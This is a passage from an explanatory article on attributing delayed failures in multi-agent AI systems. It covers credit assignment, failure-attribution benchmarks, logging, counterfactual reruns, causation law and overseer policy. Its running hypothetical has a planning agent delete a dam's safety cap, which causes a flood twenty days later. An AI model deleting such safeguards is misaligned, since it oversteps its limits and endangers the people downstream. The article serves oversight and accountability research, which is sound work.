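| Planning agent acts | Steps in 20 days | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 20 | 82% | 98% |
| Once an hour | 480 | 0.8% | 62% |
| Once a minute | 28,800 | Effectively 0 | Less than a trillionth |

The deletion caused the flood to the same extent in every row. Discounting would be a reasonable causal assumption if each step had a fixed chance of cancelling everything before it, as the automatic check did at 5% a day. That assumption is false for a deleted rule that nobody checks. Setting γ to 1 removes the shrinkage, but then every action before the flood gets the full penalty.

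Researchers have tried several ways round this. The oldest, eligibility traces, goes back to work by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and others in the early 1980s. The learner keeps a number, the trace, for each situation it has been in. At every step it multiplies all the traces by γλ, where λ is a second number between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the trace of the current situation. It also compares what happened with what it had predicted:

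δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the predicted future reward from the previous situation, and V(s′) is the prediction from the new one. The learner then corrects its prediction for each earlier situation in proportion to δ and to that situation's trace. A surprise changes the predictions for many past situations at once, with the recent ones changing most.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a trace halves about every 11 steps and is almost gone after 500. To learn across longer delays, the learner needs repeated experience. After enough simulated floods, it predicts a bad result whenever the cap is missing, so the deletion produces a negative surprise on day 0.

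Arjona-Medina and colleagues took a different approach in *RUDDER* (2019), by moving the reward to the point where the outcome became predictable. Their method has three main steps:

1. Train a neural network with a memory to predict an episode's final return from the events so far.
2. Measure how much each new event changes the prediction.
3. Give the learner that change as an immediate reward or penalty, in place of the one at the end.

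Suppose a flood gives a reward of −1 and the network predicts −0.05 at the start. The prediction drops to −0.80 when the agent deletes the cap, stays there for nineteen days, and reaches −1 when the gates open. The method assigns −0.75 to the deletion, −0.20 to the opening, and zero to the days between. Together with the initial −0.05, these add up to the original −1. Because the total is unchanged, the best policy stays the same. In the paper's tests on Atari games, the method helped most where rewards came late, as in *Bowling* and *Venture*.

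It can misattribute an outcome because the network is trained to find predictors, and some predictors are not causes. If the network misses the deletion, its prediction might drop only on day 12, when a monitoring agent reports that the cap is missing. The penalty would then fall on the report instead of the deletion.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), by Harutyunyan and colleagues, starts from the outcome and asks how likely the action was, given what happened later. It compares this with how likely the agent was to choose the action in the first place. In one version, each run with final return Z contributes the following amount to the action's score:

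(1 − π/h) × Z

π is the ordinary probability of the action and h is its probability given the return. Imagine 100 simulated runs, with the cap deleted in 10 of them. Ten runs end in a flood, and six of those ten included a deletion. Then π is 0.1 and h is 0.6, so a flood worth −1 charges the deletion with about −0.83. An equally common action that appeared in only one of the ten floods would have π = h and receive no penalty. The number of steps between the action and the flood does not enter the comparison, though the learner still has to estimate h accurately.

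This method has the same flaw as the but-for test. If another gate always releases 600, every run ends in a flood whatever gate A does. Gate A then opens no more often in runs that flood than in runs overall, so the method doesn't penalize it for opening.

Developers of long-running language-model agents have often used simpler methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times, scores each attempt at the end, and compares that score with the group's average. The basic form spreads the result evenly over every token in the attempt, so the signal doesn't weaken with distance from the outcome, but the deletion gets no more of it than a routine status message.

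*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, adds a comparison at individual steps. It finds states that several attempts passed through, then compares what the agent did next and how those attempts turned out. If some simulated attempts deleted the cap on day 0 and others left it alone, the method can score the two choices against each other. It improved on GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on WebShop, the household and shopping benchmarks. But the step scores use discounted returns, so a flood that comes much later can still count for less, and the method has little to compare when the agent rarely reaches the same state twice.

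A descendant of eligibility traces is also still in use in *VAPO* (2025), ByteDance's method for training models on long chains of reasoning. A typical λ of 0.95 reduces a signal to about 0.6% of its original strength after 100 tokens, so *VAPO* raises λ for longer responses to slow the decay. All of these methods, like the 2026 one that mixes whole-run and single-step credit, learn from many attempts, which are possible in a simulator but not with a real catastrophe. They have the same difficulty when the delayed signal is a penalty for breaking a constraint.

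### How people assign delayed errors to AI advisers

A human overseer may have to make this attribution without any algorithm. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied the problem with a naval battle game. Each player commanded five aircraft and had to protect one carrier while attacking another. A game lasted up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend and another recommended how many should attack, and the player had 30 seconds to decide. Players could see the state of the battle throughout but learned the final score only at the end.

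The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants, who each played six test games. Half saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. The researchers also varied the order of the difficulty levels and used poorly trained advisers in the easy games. They then looked at how players changed strategy from one game to the next.

Neither adviser was always right, but the timing of defence affected the score more than the timing of attacks. Players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, whereas the defence adviser tended to send several at once as soon as enemies arrived. Overriding the defence adviser would therefore usually have been the most useful correction after a bad game.

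Many players changed their attack instead. Among those who kept the same defensive strategy, early attackers often switched to attacking late after a bad game, against the attack adviser's usual recommendation. In the regression, changes after a bad game were an estimated 5.5 or so times as frequent among early attackers as among late ones (p = 0.027). The pattern differed significantly after good games (p = 0.002). But the regression uses counts, so part of the difference between early and late attackers may reflect how many players were attacking early to begin with.

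Players also became more cautious after heavy defeats. When Parakh and Feigh compared games lost by at least four points with games won by at least four, the shift towards defence was larger after the losses (p = 0.043). With a one-point threshold, the difference was not significant (p = 0.135). This caution could make things worse, because players who were already defending too early needed to take more risk. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players associated losing with too little defence, and held back their attacking aircraft because that was the easiest thing to change.

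The paper calls this pattern biased error attribution, but infers it from the players' moves. The players also answered questions about each adviser's mistakes, but the paper does not analyse their answers. A player who delayed an attack may have blamed the attack adviser, or may have wanted to keep some aircraft in reserve. The standard for a correct response is also uncertain. It comes partly from the strategies that scored best in these games and partly from runs without a human, and players who departed from those runs soon faced different situations and advice.

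The experiment had no condition with immediate feedback and none with a single adviser, so it cannot show how much of the error came from the delay or from having two advisers. *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (2025), by Brailsford and colleagues, offers some indirect support. As Parakh and Feigh summarise it, people tended to split responsibility for good outcomes between the human and the AI but assign bad ones to a single party, though not consistently the same one.

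At the dam, a supervisor with the same habits might slow down the gate agents after the flood and leave the planning agent free to delete the next cap. Parakh and Feigh recommend interfaces that show how much each decision contributed to the result. Designers of such an interface for the dam would first need a way to find the deletion among twenty days of logged actions.

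## Searching an AI agent system's record for the decisive step

Finding one deletion among twenty days of logged actions is an example of automated failure attribution. In this task, a program receives the log of a failed run by several language-model agents and must identify the agent at fault and the decisive step, which is the step judged to have caused the failure.

### The Who&When benchmark

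*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and a benchmark called Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failed attempts by 127 agent systems to answer questions that required research or calculation. An algorithm assembled the teams of agents behind 126 of the attempts, which average 9 steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and average about 29 steps.

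Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15–30% of their first answers and settled these by discussion. The researchers then tested three ways for language models to search each log: reading it all at once, reading one step at a time until they found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best scores were 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the decisive step. On the long runs, no method found more than 8.8% of the decisive steps.

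Newer models do much better. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, reported these results from prompting models directly:

| Model | Short runs: right step | Short runs: right agent | Long runs: right step | Long runs: right agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 66.7% | 35.7% | 82.1% |
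| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 61.9% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 65.1% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (small open model) | 12.7% | 30.2% | 0% | 46.4% |

Every percentage in the table is consistent with a test set of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half of each part of the benchmark. If that was the test set, Opus 5 found the right step in 32 of the short runs and 10 of the long ones, and Opus 4.8 found it in one more long run. With so few long runs, Opus 5's score of 35.7% on them is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 21% and 54%.

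Zheng and colleagues also tested whether small models' internal activations contain information about the decisive step that is missing from the models' answers. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, on seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On the short runs, the probes picked the right step 36.5–47.6% of the time, while the best prompted answers from the same models were right 11–24% of the time. On the long runs, the probes were right 18–29% of the time and the best prompted answers 4–18%.

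This comparison favours the probes, because they learned from labelled runs and the prompted models did not. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a ranking program on labelled logs using only the words and letter sequences in each step, and it found the right step in 37.5% of the 126 short runs. Much of what the probes recovered may therefore be available from the text alone to any program trained on enough labels. A second experiment by Zheng and colleagues is better evidence that the models themselves contain the information. They connected the parts of each model that attend to the faulty step to the parts that write the answer. This raised the accuracy of all seven models on the short runs to 22–38%, though the researchers still needed labelled runs to choose which parts to connect.

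### What a high score means

A program can get some answers right without reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the first step is correct in 16% of the short runs in Who&When, and always naming the last step in 12% of the long ones. The best original result on the long runs was below 12%. Opus 5 scores well above both figures, so it must be using information from the log.

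The labels also have problems. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the software around the agents crashed in 26 of the 58 long runs. In 25 of those 26, that software supplied the final answer, but the labels identify an agent as responsible every time. An agent may well have made an error before the crash, but correcting it would not necessarily have saved the run.

Researchers can avoid the cost of expert labels by planting an error in a run, since they then know where it is. *CatchBench* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection built this way, with 12,326 runs based on 26 earlier benchmarks. The ranking program from Duan and colleagues found the exact step in 90.9% of the collection's text runs, but in only 27.1% of natural failures from another benchmark. It still scored 86.8% on the planted errors when the researchers hid the task and masked the content words.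 On runs from agent frameworks it had not seen in training, it scored 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% from always naming the last step. The program seems to have learned, in part, to recognize planted errors, which would be little help with a real catastrophe.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, let τ be the actual run, and let τ(i,t) be the run after someone corrects what agent i did at step t. The error is decisive if

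Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several errors meet this condition, the benchmark uses the earliest.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

t\* = the smallest t such that every possible continuation after step t fails

In the dam example, these definitions identify steps twenty days apart. Under the first, the decisive step is the planning agent's deletion of the cap on day 0, because leaving the cap in place would have prevented the flood and no earlier action was an error. Under the second, it is a gate agent's action on day 20, when the flood became inevitable. Until then, someone could still have restored the cap, or the gate agents could have kept their gates shut. Suppose ten gates that each release 60 opened one after another, too late for anyone to shut them again. The decisive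 step under the second definition would be the opening of the ninth gate, which raised the release from 480 to 540, even though the other nine agents did the same thing.

An engineer who wants to know which agent to repair needs the first answer. The second is more useful for working out how late a monitor could still have stepped in. A program that gives one answer when the benchmark's label is the other gets no credit, even if its analysis of the run is sound. Naagarajan and Streif found that a language model tended to name an early cause when the label was the point at which the agent gave up. On one set of runs, telling the model about this convention raised its accuracy from 41% to 85%.

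Chen and colleagues add a principle about roles. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose job is to check facts misses the error, they attribute the failure to the checker, because the run was recoverable until then. Suppose an inspection agent at the dam was supposed to check the cap on day 12 and reported that all was well. Under the principle, the decisive step is on day 12, but by the formula the flood was still avoidable until day 20. Unlike the formula, the principle requires a judgement about whose duty it was to prevent the failure.

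Some failures have no point of no return. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failed runs in which an agent handled airline or retail customers, looking for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer achieve the goal. They found one in only 66 runs, or 11%. In most of the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and by convention the label went to the point where it gave up. Across the agents and benchmarks they examined, the share of failures with a verifiable point of no return ranged from 0% to 87%. Omissions are especially hard to find by searching a log. If an agent should have restored the cap but never tried, the log has no entry for the missing action.

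### Runs with more than one cause

A benchmark with one right answer per run cannot represent joint causes. Suppose the harm is that villagers drowned without warning, and that either keeping the cap or leaving the alarm on would have saved them. Under the rule of taking the earliest error, the only correct answer is deleting the cap. A program that answers "muting the alarm" therefore scores zero, the same as one that picks a routine status message.

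Overdetermined harms are even harder to attribute. Suppose the dam never had a cap and two gates each released 600, one just after the other. Correcting either gate agent alone still leaves enough water for a flood, so if everything else stays the same, the run has no decisive error. Zhang and colleagues, however, specify that the actions after the correction also become correct. On that reading, the first gate agent is decisive, but only because correcting it also corrects the second. The second agent is not decisive, because the first gate is already open when the second acts.

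Researchers know about this problem. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that a failed run "may contain multiple agent–step pairs satisfying this counterfactual criterion", then follow the benchmark in choosing the earliest. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, justify the same choice partly by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. This justification is weak because an explanation that names only the later error is just as simple.

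*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers errors that no single correction can repair. For these, its method chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most. With two gates of 600, each correction halves the water, so the two tie and the method still has to pick one.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows a failure to have more than one responsible step. Three experts independently marked every step that they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks steps by how many experts marked them and compares this ranking with one from a language model that has analysed the log several times. Scores run from 0 to 1, with most weight on the top of the ranking. On the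 long runs, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking.

In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at attribution than they are. This is at least partly right, because those benchmarks count reasonable answers as wrong. But a ranking score of 0.44 is not directly comparable with an accuracy of 14%, and some of the disagreement among experts may come from oversights rather than differences in judgment. Expert votes also cannot show whether several actions were all necessary or each sufficient on its own. For example, all three experts might mark both gates whether each gate released 300 or 600.

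### What the log has to contain

Chen and colleagues note that the logs in Who&When record what each agent produced but not everything it received. They estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from such logs. At the dam, an output-only log would show the gate agents opening their gates on day 20, but not whether their instructions still described the cap as active. That missing information could determine whether the error was theirs or came from someone else.

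Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, with full logs and software for running each system again. They removed parts of the logs to see how much each part helped. These are the results for a program that could search the log and look up details as needed:

| Log contains | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
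| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The fuller record raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, a relative gain of 76%, but the program still missed the decisive step in 70% of runs. Early errors were the hardest to find in the Magentic-One runs, where accuracy was 52% when the decisive step came in the last third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may show no effects until much later, while late errors tend to leave an obvious contradiction or a failed command nearby. A deletion on day 0 that floods a village on day 20 would be one of the early errors that are hardest to find.

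Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, list four things to record at each step: the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, what it actually did, and what it then observed. Combining this list with the fields in TraceElephant and the problems above gives a fairly demanding specification:

- the order of the steps and the agent that took each one
- the complete input to each agent, including its instructions and the messages it could see
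- its reasoning and its output
- every use of a tool, with the arguments, the result and any error
- the configuration and code of the whole system
- crashes and automatic actions in the surrounding software

A log that meets this specification is enough for reading what happened. Testing what would have happened otherwise takes more.

### Checking the answer by correcting the step

Some methods propose a decisive step and then check whether correcting it would have made the run succeed. Liao and colleagues start from the step where the failure became visible and trace backwards through the information each step used. They also look for loops in which agents keep repeating something that isn't working. This leaves at most four candidates. A language model then judges whether a small repair to each one would have prevented the failure.

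With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the method found the right step in 50.0% of the short runs and 32.8% of the long ones, 4.4 and 3.45 percentage points above the previous best. The gain on the long runs is about two runs out of 58. The check relies only on the model's output, since nobody reruns the system. Wang and colleagues also simulate their corrections with a language model and report gains in step accuracy of up to 8.27%.

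Chen and colleagues reran the system. Their program proposed candidate steps from the full log, restarted the run from the relevant point with a change, and checked the result. Average step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, about six more runs out of 220, and agent accuracy barely changed. The gain is small, but the program mostly replayed single steps, which may not reveal an effect that takes much longer to appear.

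Researchers can also judge a method by whether its corrections work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a 2025 method based on causal inference found the right step 36.2% of the time, and that the fixes it validated improved task success by an average of 22.4%. Testing fixes is useful when a failure has several causes, because a fix can succeed even if it changes a different step from the one the annotators chose.

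Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that attributing a failure to something in an agent's history should rest on evidence from an actual rerun, because reading a finished log cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They describe several methods that rerun agents from an intermediate point, but found no report of how closely any method's restored run matched the original.

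In their own experiment, the researchers saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then restored copies of each state and continued with a fixed script. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. The final grades were the same throughout, so comparing outcomes alone would have missed the problem. The experiment used no language model, and it does not show how much such mismatches would change the behaviour of real agents.

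The causal models of Triantafyllou and colleagues keep chance events, such as rain, the same in the actual run and the imagined one. Saving the random numbers does the same for a real system, but it may be impossible with a language model that runs on another company's servers. In that case, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend repeating both the original and the corrected version many times and comparing how often each fails.

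The rerun also has to change the action being tested. If an investigator edited the gate agents' messages to report that the cap was in place but left the cap deleted, the rerun would test only the effect of what the agents had been told. To test the deletion itself, the investigator would have to restore the whole system to its state on day 0, keep the cap, and rerun all twenty days.

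## Deciding when the evidence cannot show which action did it

A rerun needs records, and a catastrophe can destroy them. Suppose the flood at the dam wipes the gate agents' logs and leaves only a meter reading of the total release. If two gates can each release 600 and the meter shows 1,200, both were open, and both agents' actions were causes because either release alone was enough for the flood. If the meter shows 600, only one gate was open, so only one agent caused the flood, but nobody can tell which.

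The American Law Institute's draft *Restatement of the Law Third* (2005) makes the same distinction using an invented laboratory worker, Abby. She falls ill years after working with two solvents from different manufacturers, each containing a toxic chemical. If the chemicals act on the body in exactly the same way, exposure to each is a cause of her disease. But if they act in different ways and probably only one made her ill, she can't prove which manufacturer harmed her.

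### The probability of causation

The probability of causation is the probability that a harm which followed an action would not have occurred without it. The usual way to estimate it is from the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of harm with the action divided by the rate without it:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 1,000 dams run a new version of the gate software and 30 of them flood in a year, while 10 of 1,000 similar dams with the old version flood. The relative risk is 3. About 10 of the 30 floods would have happened anyway, so the probability that the new software caused any one of them is 20/30, or 67%. If only 15 of the dams with the new software had flooded, the relative risk would be 1.5 and the probability 5/15, or 33%.

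An overseer of AI agents can sometimes rerun the events leading to a single accident many times, with and without the suspect action, and measure how often the harm occurs in each case.

### Why courts adopted a doubled risk

A civil claimant generally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. The formula gives 50% at a relative risk of 2, so some courts reasoned that a higher relative risk met the standard. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes two rulings from 1982 that applied this reasoning to people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccination.

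According to the American Law Institute, courts treated a qualified expert's opinion as sufficient evidence until the early 1980s. Litigation over the herbicide Agent Orange and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin then made some courts doubt that juries could choose between conflicting experts, and these courts looked for fixed scientific thresholds. *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces* reports that insurance schemes in some countries also use one of these thresholds, accepting a cancer as work-related if the exposure doubled the risk.

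*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, describes a common criticism of the threshold. If the new gate software raised the number of floods from 10 to 21, its maker might have to pay for all 21, although the software caused only about 11. If it raised the number from 10 to 19, the maker might pay for none, although the software caused about 9.

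A relative risk is also only an average. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a relative risk of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk for 10% of people with a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. The formula gives a probability of causation of 80% for someone in the small group and 9% for anyone else, so the overall figure of 33% is wrong for everybody.

Evidence about the individual can therefore matter more than the threshold. Suppose genes account for half of the cases that occur without exposure, and tests show that the claimant doesn't have those genes. A relative risk just above 1.5 then puts the probability that exposure caused the claimant's disease over 50%. For reasons like this, the American Law Institute's draft calls a fixed requirement of doubled risk "usually inappropriate". South Korea's Supreme Court was more sceptical of group figures. It held, according to *Epidemiological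 evidence in law*, that a correlation between a risk factor and a disease with many causes shows a raised risk, but not necessarily that the factor caused the disease.

### When the harm only came sooner

The formula can miss harms that would have happened anyway, but later. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two pairs of twins, where one twin in each pair is exposed to something dangerous. In the first pair, the exposed twin dies early and the other dies later, before the study ends. In the second pair, both survive. Since one exposed twin and one unexposed twin have died, the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 0, even though the exposure hastened the exposed twin's death.

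The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins developed this objection. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says that equating the two quantities without qualification is one of the most common errors expert witnesses make, and that the error has entered court precedents and legislation. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, sets out the arithmetic. If, among 100 exposed people who fell ill, the exposure made 20 ill who would otherwise have stayed healthy and made another 60 ill sooner, the probability of causation is (20 + 60)/100, or 80%. But if the exposure affects only a small proportion of exposed people, the usual formula gives roughly 20/100, or 20%.

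Correcting the estimate requires knowing how many cases the exposure hastened, and Höfler notes that the biological models needed for this are rarely available. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* concludes that a relative risk above 2 is not necessary for proof, except under biological assumptions that are seldom known to hold. Schachtman Law replies that such objections may be true, but whoever relies on them still has the burden of proof. That is a fair argument about who should lose when evidence is missing, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

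A high probability of causation doesn't always justify a full award. Green and colleagues point out that someone who only made another person's chronic back pain start sooner owes less than someone who caused a lifetime of it.

### The bounds that Tian and Pearl derived

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived bounds on the probability of causation that hold when the mechanism is unknown. If the exposed and unexposed groups are alike in other respects, the lower bound is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. This is the usual estimate written differently. The upper bound is usually 100%, so a relative risk of 3 means a probability between 67% and 100%.

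The usual estimate is exact only if the exposure never prevents the harm. Suppose the new gate software prevented 5 of the 10 floods that would have happened anyway and caused 25 others. There would still be 30 floods, but the probability that the software caused a particular one would be 25/30, or 83%. This analysis treats a harm as either happening or not, so it covers hastened harms only if the description of the harm includes a date.

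The groups are often not alike, because people choose their own exposures. Tian and Pearl show that combining a randomised trial with ordinary records can still give a lower bound:

probability of causation ≥ (D − D₀) / E

D is the death rate in the whole population, D₀ is the death rate in the trial among people who did not get the drug, and E is the proportion of the population who took the drug and died.

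In their invented lawsuit, a man has died after choosing to take a drug. In the trial, 1.6% of patients given the drug died, compared with 1.4% of those not given it, so the usual formula puts the probability that the drug caused his death at only 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of all patients take the drug, and 0.2% of users and 2.8% of non-users die, evidently because terminally ill patients avoid it. D, the share of all patients who die, is therefore 1.5%, and E, the share who take the drug and die, is 0.1%. The lower bound is (1.5 − 1.4)/0.1, or 100%. The trial shows that 1.4% of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. The non-users who died make up that entire 1.4%, so every user who died would have lived without the drug.

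Small errors in the data could overturn this striking result. If the trial had found a death rate of 1.5% without the drug instead of 1.4%, the lower bound would have been 0. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such bounds by using whatever is known about the causal structure.

### How courts handle an unknown source

In Abby's case, suppose each chemical raises the risk tenfold and the two risks add up. Out of every 19 people with her exposures and her disease, 1 would have fallen ill anyway, 9 are ill because of the first chemical and 9 because of the second. There is a 95% chance that one of the manufacturers made Abby ill, but only a 47% chance for each, so she gets nothing under the ordinary standard of proof.

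**Shifting the burden.** In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns towards a third at the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show who had fired it. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury. Abby would qualify for this rule under the American Law Institute's draft, which applies it if the claimant sues everyone who might have caused the harm, proves that each of them wrongfully put her at risk, and can't reasonably be expected to prove which one caused it.

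**Market share.** *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, the drug in the *Enright* case. About 200 companies had made it, and the claimant couldn't identify the one that had supplied her mother. The same court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each had to pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it hadn't made the DES her mother took.

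With enough victims, charging each company its market share of every claim makes it pay for roughly the harm it did. A company with 20% of the market probably caused about 200 out of 1,000 similar injuries, and paying 20% of each claim costs it as much as paying 200 claims in full. The argument doesn't work for a single catastrophe, because a company that paid 20% of the loss from one flood would have caused either all of that loss or none of it.

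**Increased risk.** In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos at several jobs and developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Doctors could not tell which employer's asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held each employer that had materially increased the risk liable in full. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Many former employers were insolvent, so victims would have lost much of their compensation, and Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months.

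The UK Supreme Court later confirmed that claimants in these cases don't have to show a doubled risk. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the employer had to pay in full even though it had increased a woman's risk by only 18%, which gives a probability of causation of about 15% by the usual formula.

**Loss of a chance.** In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor negligently failed to diagnose stomach cancer in a patient who had a 37.5% chance of survival. The patient would probably have died anyway, so his family would have lost under the ordinary standard. The highest court in Massachusetts treated the lost chance as the injury and upheld an award of 37.5% of the full loss. The House of Lords had rejected this approach in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a delay in treatment had reduced a patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%.

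The table compares the effects of these rules. The second column concerns a defendant who was careless but did not cause the harm.

| Rule | Careless defendant who did no harm | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard | Pays only if wrongly found to be the probable cause | Gets nothing if no suspect passes 50% |
| *Summers* | May pay the whole loss | Fully compensated |
| *Sindell* | Pays its market share | Loses the shares of makers that are missing or insolvent |
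| *Fairchild*, as restored by Parliament | May pay the whole loss | Fully compensated if one employer or insurer can pay |
| *Barker* | Pays its share of the risk | Loses the shares of insolvent employers |
| Loss of a chance | Pays for the lost chance | Gets part of the loss, even if the carelessness was in fact fatal |

American courts had not extended proportional awards to toxic-substance cases in general by 2011, according to Green and colleagues, although Judge Richard Posner and others had argued for them.

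### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older ones. Member states have to write it into national law by the same date, so a claimant has to check what the relevant country has enacted.

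The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects. Only individuals can claim compensation. The villagers could seek it for injuries and ruined homes, but not for property they used only for work.

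The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court must presume the link in either of two situations:

- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- Proof is excessively difficult even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence, and the claimant shows that the link is likely.

The second presumption suits claims about AI because the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works internally. The defendant can rebut either presumption. The court must also presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, and the preamble extends this to products that lack legally required logging. A manufacturer therefore can't benefit from leaving out logs that would have recorded what its agent did.

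These presumptions link a defect to a harm, but the directive has no express rule for cases where either of two companies' products might have caused the harm. If both gate agents had a defect that typically leads to floods, a court could perhaps presume that each defect caused the flood and leave the companies to rebut that, much as in *Summers*.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, such as the maker of a product and the maker of its defective component, the victim can recover all of it from any one of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the rest. A manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek a contribution from a small software company whose component it uses. A company's liability does not shrink when a third party, such as a hacker, helped cause the harm, but it may shrink if the victim was at fault.

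The right to compensation normally expires 10 years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to emerge. The longer limit covers slow diseases but not dormant defects. If an error in the gate software first caused a flood in year 12, the victims' injuries would appear immediately, so the 10-year limit would apply. However, a substantial modification starts a new period and, according to the preamble, an AI system's continuous learning can count as such a modification.

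### Whom an overseer should act against

Suppose exactly one of three gate agents caused the flood, and the probability that it was agent A, based on the surviving evidence, is 50%, with 30% for B and 20% for C. The loss is 100, and each agent has a different owner.

If the overseer is deciding who should pay, the ordinary civil standard requires a probability above 50%. The probability that A caused the flood is exactly 50%, so no owner pays and the villagers bear the whole loss. If the overseer charges only the most likely suspect, A's owner pays 100 and is the wrong party half the time. If the overseer charges all three owners in proportion to the probabilities, they pay 50, 30 and 20. Owners whose agents did not cause the flood then pay an average total of 62 per flood, compared with 50 if only A's owner pays. But no owner pays more than 50 for any one flood, and if such floods are common,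 each owner pays for about as much harm as its agent causes.

Preventing another flood is a different problem. Suppose leaving the responsible agent unrestricted will cause a further loss of 100, restricting it prevents that loss without causing any other, and restricting an innocent agent wastes some useful work. The table shows the average total loss under each policy. Acting in proportion means restricting A at 50% strength, B at 30% and C at 20%, with losses and benefits scaled to match.

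| Policy | Restricting an innocent agent costs 10 | Costs 80 | Costs 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict none | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Restrict A only | 55 | 90 | 125 |
| Restrict all in proportion | 68 | 112 | 155 |
| Restrict all fully | 20 | 160 | 300 |

The best policy is to restrict all three agents when mistakes cost 10, only A when they cost 80, and none when they cost 150. More generally, an agent is worth restricting if

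p > C / (C + H)

where p is the probability that it was responsible, C is the cost of restricting an innocent agent, and H is the cost of leaving the responsible one alone. The civil standard of 50% is the special case in which the two mistakes are equally bad. After a catastrophe, H may be far larger than C. If it is 99 times as large, the overseer should restrict any agent with more than a 1% chance of having been responsible.

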